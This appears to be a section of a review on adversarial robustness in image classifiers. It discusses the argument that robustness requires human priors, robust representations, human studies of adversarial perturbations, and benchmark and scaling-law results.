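Adversarially trained networks have more meaningful-looking gradients and work better for style transfer, although the only information about human vision in their training is the limit on the attacker's changes. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that a model can be both robust and interpretable only if its training includes human priors. A prior is a preference for some solutions over others that doesn't come from the data.

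### The argument

Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Training for accuracy rewards any pattern that predicts the label.
2. Photographs and their labels contain no information about which of those patterns people use.
3. People decide which changes to an image count as small.
4. A preference for patterns that survive those changes must therefore come from something other than accuracy on natural data. It can come from the training method, as in adversarial training, or from images that someone has filtered, as in the robustified dataset.

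The two-coordinate example shows why accuracy can't determine which features are robust. Suppose we record coordinate 2 in units a tenth of the size, so that its numbers become ten times larger. The data contain the same information, and the best classifier gives the same answers, with 92% accuracy. But an L2 attack of size 0.5, which previously lowered its accuracy to 2%, now lowers it only to 82%. The robustness of coordinate 2 therefore depends on the units we use to measure the attacker's change, and the data don't determine which units to use.

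Real training isn't quite this neutral, since very wide networks learn large-scale features first, but they still learn the fragile ones later.

The argument shows that accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness, but not that a person must specify the permitted changes, because a network's architecture or training task could happen to favour the patterns people use. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, point out that convolutional layers already encode a human choice that shifting an object across a picture shouldn't change how the network analyses it. If every design decision like this counts as a human prior, the claim that robustness has to come from human priors can hardly be false. The version worth testing is that robustness to small changes requires training or data that account for those changes.

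### Explanations that are faithful or meaningful, but not both

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that researchers can't produce explanations of a network that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the network unless they change how they train it. One common way to explain a network is to search for the image that most strongly activates one of its units. For a standard network the result often looks like noise, so researchers add constraints that favour smooth or natural-looking images. Ilyas and colleagues argue that these constraints make the explanation less faithful, because they hide faint patterns that the network uses but that mean nothing to people.

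The fixed-target experiment supports the premise that networks can use such patterns to classify ordinary photographs. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues add that when a constraint improves a picture, it is hard to tell which parts come from the network and which from the constraint.

But the corollary applies mainly to explanations that consist of recognisable pictures. A researcher could instead report that a network relies on fine detail of a certain frequency that is more common in photographs of cats. That statement could be accurate, and a reader could understand it without being able to see the pattern. The size of the problem also depends on how much the network relies on fragile patterns when it classifies natural images, which remains in dispute.

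Two studies disagree about how well people can anticipate these networks' decisions. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could reliably anticipate the labels that machines gave to images designed to fool the machines, including collages and pictures resembling television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement between people and networks, which fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and the answers on offer. Some of people's apparent understanding came from guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Many of the images were not small perturbations of photographs, so neither result directly tests the corollary.

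### Adversarial training as a prior

If adversarial training acts as a human prior, the features it produces should look more like the ones people use. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues tested this with two ResNet-50s, one trained in the standard way and one adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 3. For each network, they changed one photograph x₁ until its last-layer activations were close to those of an unrelated photograph x₂, using the same matching procedure that produced the robustified dataset. As with the rebuilt images, the result looked like x₂ with the robust network and usually still looked like x₁ with the standard one. Matching with the robust network also gave recognisable results for photographs of classes absent from its training data.

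This result does not follow trivially from adversarial training, which teaches a network not to respond much to changes of size 3. When the researchers limited how far the search could move from x₁, the robust network's representation came close to that of x₂ only once the limit was far larger than 3. The training had therefore affected the network's behaviour well outside the region it covered.

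They also maximised single units of the representation. In the robust network, maximising a given unit produced the same recognisable pattern, such as stripes or red limbs, whether they started from noise or from different photographs. The standard network's units mostly produced images that meant nothing to people. A standard VGG-16 did better with added constraints but remained well short of the robust network.

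The prior reduced accuracy on unmodified images, and the drop was larger with more classes. Accuracy fell from 98.01% to 92.39% on the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet, and from 76.13% to 57.90% on the full 1,000 classes.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers judged the pictures themselves, and a picture can look meaningful to someone who knows which photograph it should resemble. The argument also relies on people ignoring the changes that the training makes a network ignore, and only experiments with people can test whether they do.

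### What people see in the perturbations

Three studies measured how people respond to perturbations made with neural networks. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) showed people images for a fraction of a second. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gave them unlimited viewing time. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared perturbations from standard and adversarially trained networks.

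| Study | Participants | Viewing time | Budget | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 38 | 63 or 71 ms, then masking patterns | L∞ 32/255 | Error rate about 4 to 9 points higher than with flipped perturbations |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | 389 to 396 per experiment | Unlimited | L∞ 2/255 to 16/255 | 52% of choices followed the perturbation at 2/255, where chance is 50% |
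| Gaziv and colleagues, robust network | 119 | 200 ms | L2 30 | About 90% of answers no longer named the original class |

Elsayed and colleagues designed their perturbations to fool ten networks at once, after adding a layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does. Participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, some images had the perturbation added upside down. Flipping preserves a perturbation's size and texture, but the flipped version almost never fools a network. Participants were tested on up to three class pairs, giving 91 combinations of participant and pair. Accuracy was lower with the unflipped perturbation than with the flipped one in 61 of them.

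The effect size in the table comes from Veerabadran and colleagues. They report an experiment with the same design and the same number of participants in every group, so it is probably the same data. They caution that large perturbations may simply cover up important parts of an image. Without a time limit, people still made slightly more errors with the proper perturbation (13.5%) than with the control (8.9%).

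Another test by Elsayed and colleagues is less open to this objection. They showed people, for instance, an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and allowed only the answers "cat" and "dog". People chose the class the perturbation targeted more often than chance in all three class pairs, which damage to the image alone wouldn't explain.

Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller changes. In one experiment, participants saw two versions of the same photograph, perturbed towards different classes, and chose the one that looked more like a given class, such as a cat. At a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one for CIFAR-10, people's choices matched the perturbation on 52% of trials. The choices of a network not used to make the perturbations matched on 85.3%. Chance was 50%, so people were slightly sensitive to such changes, but much less so than the network.

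This small effect is evidence against a literal claim that people can't perceive the patterns, but it also supports the hypothesis, because a bug peculiar to one network shouldn't push people towards the attacker's class. The shared signal may still not be a non-robust feature. Attacking many networks together favours whatever they have in common, which may include faint traces of ordinary features such as outlines. Participants' choices correlated weakly (0.16) with how strongly edges appeared in the perturbations.

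Gaziv and colleagues tested how people respond to perturbations made with single ResNet-50s on Restricted ImageNet, the nine-class dataset from the relabelling experiments. Perturbations made with a standard network barely affected people even at an L2 budget of 30, ten times the budget in the relabelling experiments. This is good evidence that people don't use most of what a standard network responds to.

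At the same budget, changes made with a network adversarially trained at an L2 radius of 3 had a large effect on people. When the attack targeted a particular class, people named that class about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Blending in a real picture of the target class within the same budget did not have this effect. In a separate test, where the changes were meant only to disrupt the original class, varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 ms made little difference. Disrupting people's answers as much as the robust network's typically took changes about twice as large.

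These results are stronger evidence that adversarial training acts as a human prior than researchers' own judgments of pictures, because the participants didn't know which class the attack targeted. They also show that a norm describes human perception imperfectly. A budget of 30, spread evenly, changes each colour value by about 20 brightness steps, and people's answers are stable under random changes of that size. But some changes within the budget make people see a different animal, so a network that ignored every change within it would miss differences that people see.

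### Scale, architecture and the best current models

The most robust models still come from adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, the standard leaderboard, which measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model, a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024 or earlier, classifies 93.6% of unmodified images correctly and 75.28% under an L∞ attack of 8/255. The best standard model on record scores 99.5% on unmodified images. The table gives averages over all models. Its last column compares accuracy on unmodified images with published figures for standard models of exactly the same architecture, where available.

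| Dataset and attack | Models | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Difference from standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −13.96 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 points |

The baselines come from other people's training runs, so part of each difference may reflect training recipes and extra data.

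Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined how far scale could raise these numbers. They adversarially trained networks with between 6 and 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, then fitted the loss with the formula

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of images. B′ and E′ depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E′ stays. The fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with perfectly realistic images. Their best network reached 74% under AutoAttack after more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations of training, and they estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude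 is very uncertain, but it suggests that scale alone is an impractical route.

They estimate that people also score about 90%, from a small test on attacked images that had fooled their best network. The remaining errors arise because the attack sometimes changes an image so much that its original label no longer fits, so the usual L∞ budget includes some changes that people don't regard as harmless. On this estimate, the best model is about 15 points behind people. The comparison favors people, however, because the attacks targeted the network, and nobody can compute the gradients needed to attack a human brain in the same way.

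We can't tell from scaling laws for adversarial training whether scale improves robustness without an adversary. Veerabadran and colleagues cite studies in which networks became more robust as their training data grew. They also cite studies that credit training on several tasks, explicit representations of depth and objects, or recurrent connections, which feed a network's outputs back into it. These findings count against the idea that only a norm-based adversary can help. But an improvement over a standard network can still be small in absolute terms, since a standard ResNet-50 keeps only 0.13% accuracy on ImageNet under an L2 attack of size 3.

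*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) proposes that robustness can emerge from oscillatory predictive learning, without adversarial training or cleaning the image first. If this method reached a robust accuracy near 75% on CIFAR-10 and strong attacks confirmed it, that would refute the claim that training must refer to the permitted changes. The robustness that adv-KIP images seemed to produce vanished under AutoAttack, which is a reason for caution.

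Human vision isn't clearly a counterexample, even though nobody trained people against an L2 budget. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people with unlimited time may resist attacks through feedback and sideways connections in the brain, which the networks they attacked lack. They also allow that people may be vulnerable to attacks that don't transfer from such networks. Gaziv and colleagues don't claim that human robustness comes from adversarial training.

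But people resist these perturbations partly because researchers chose the perturbation budgets so that people would see no change of class. Human vision still shows that a system can resist such changes without being trained against a norm-based adversary, but it doesn't show that a network trained only for accuracy on photographs would learn to ignore them.
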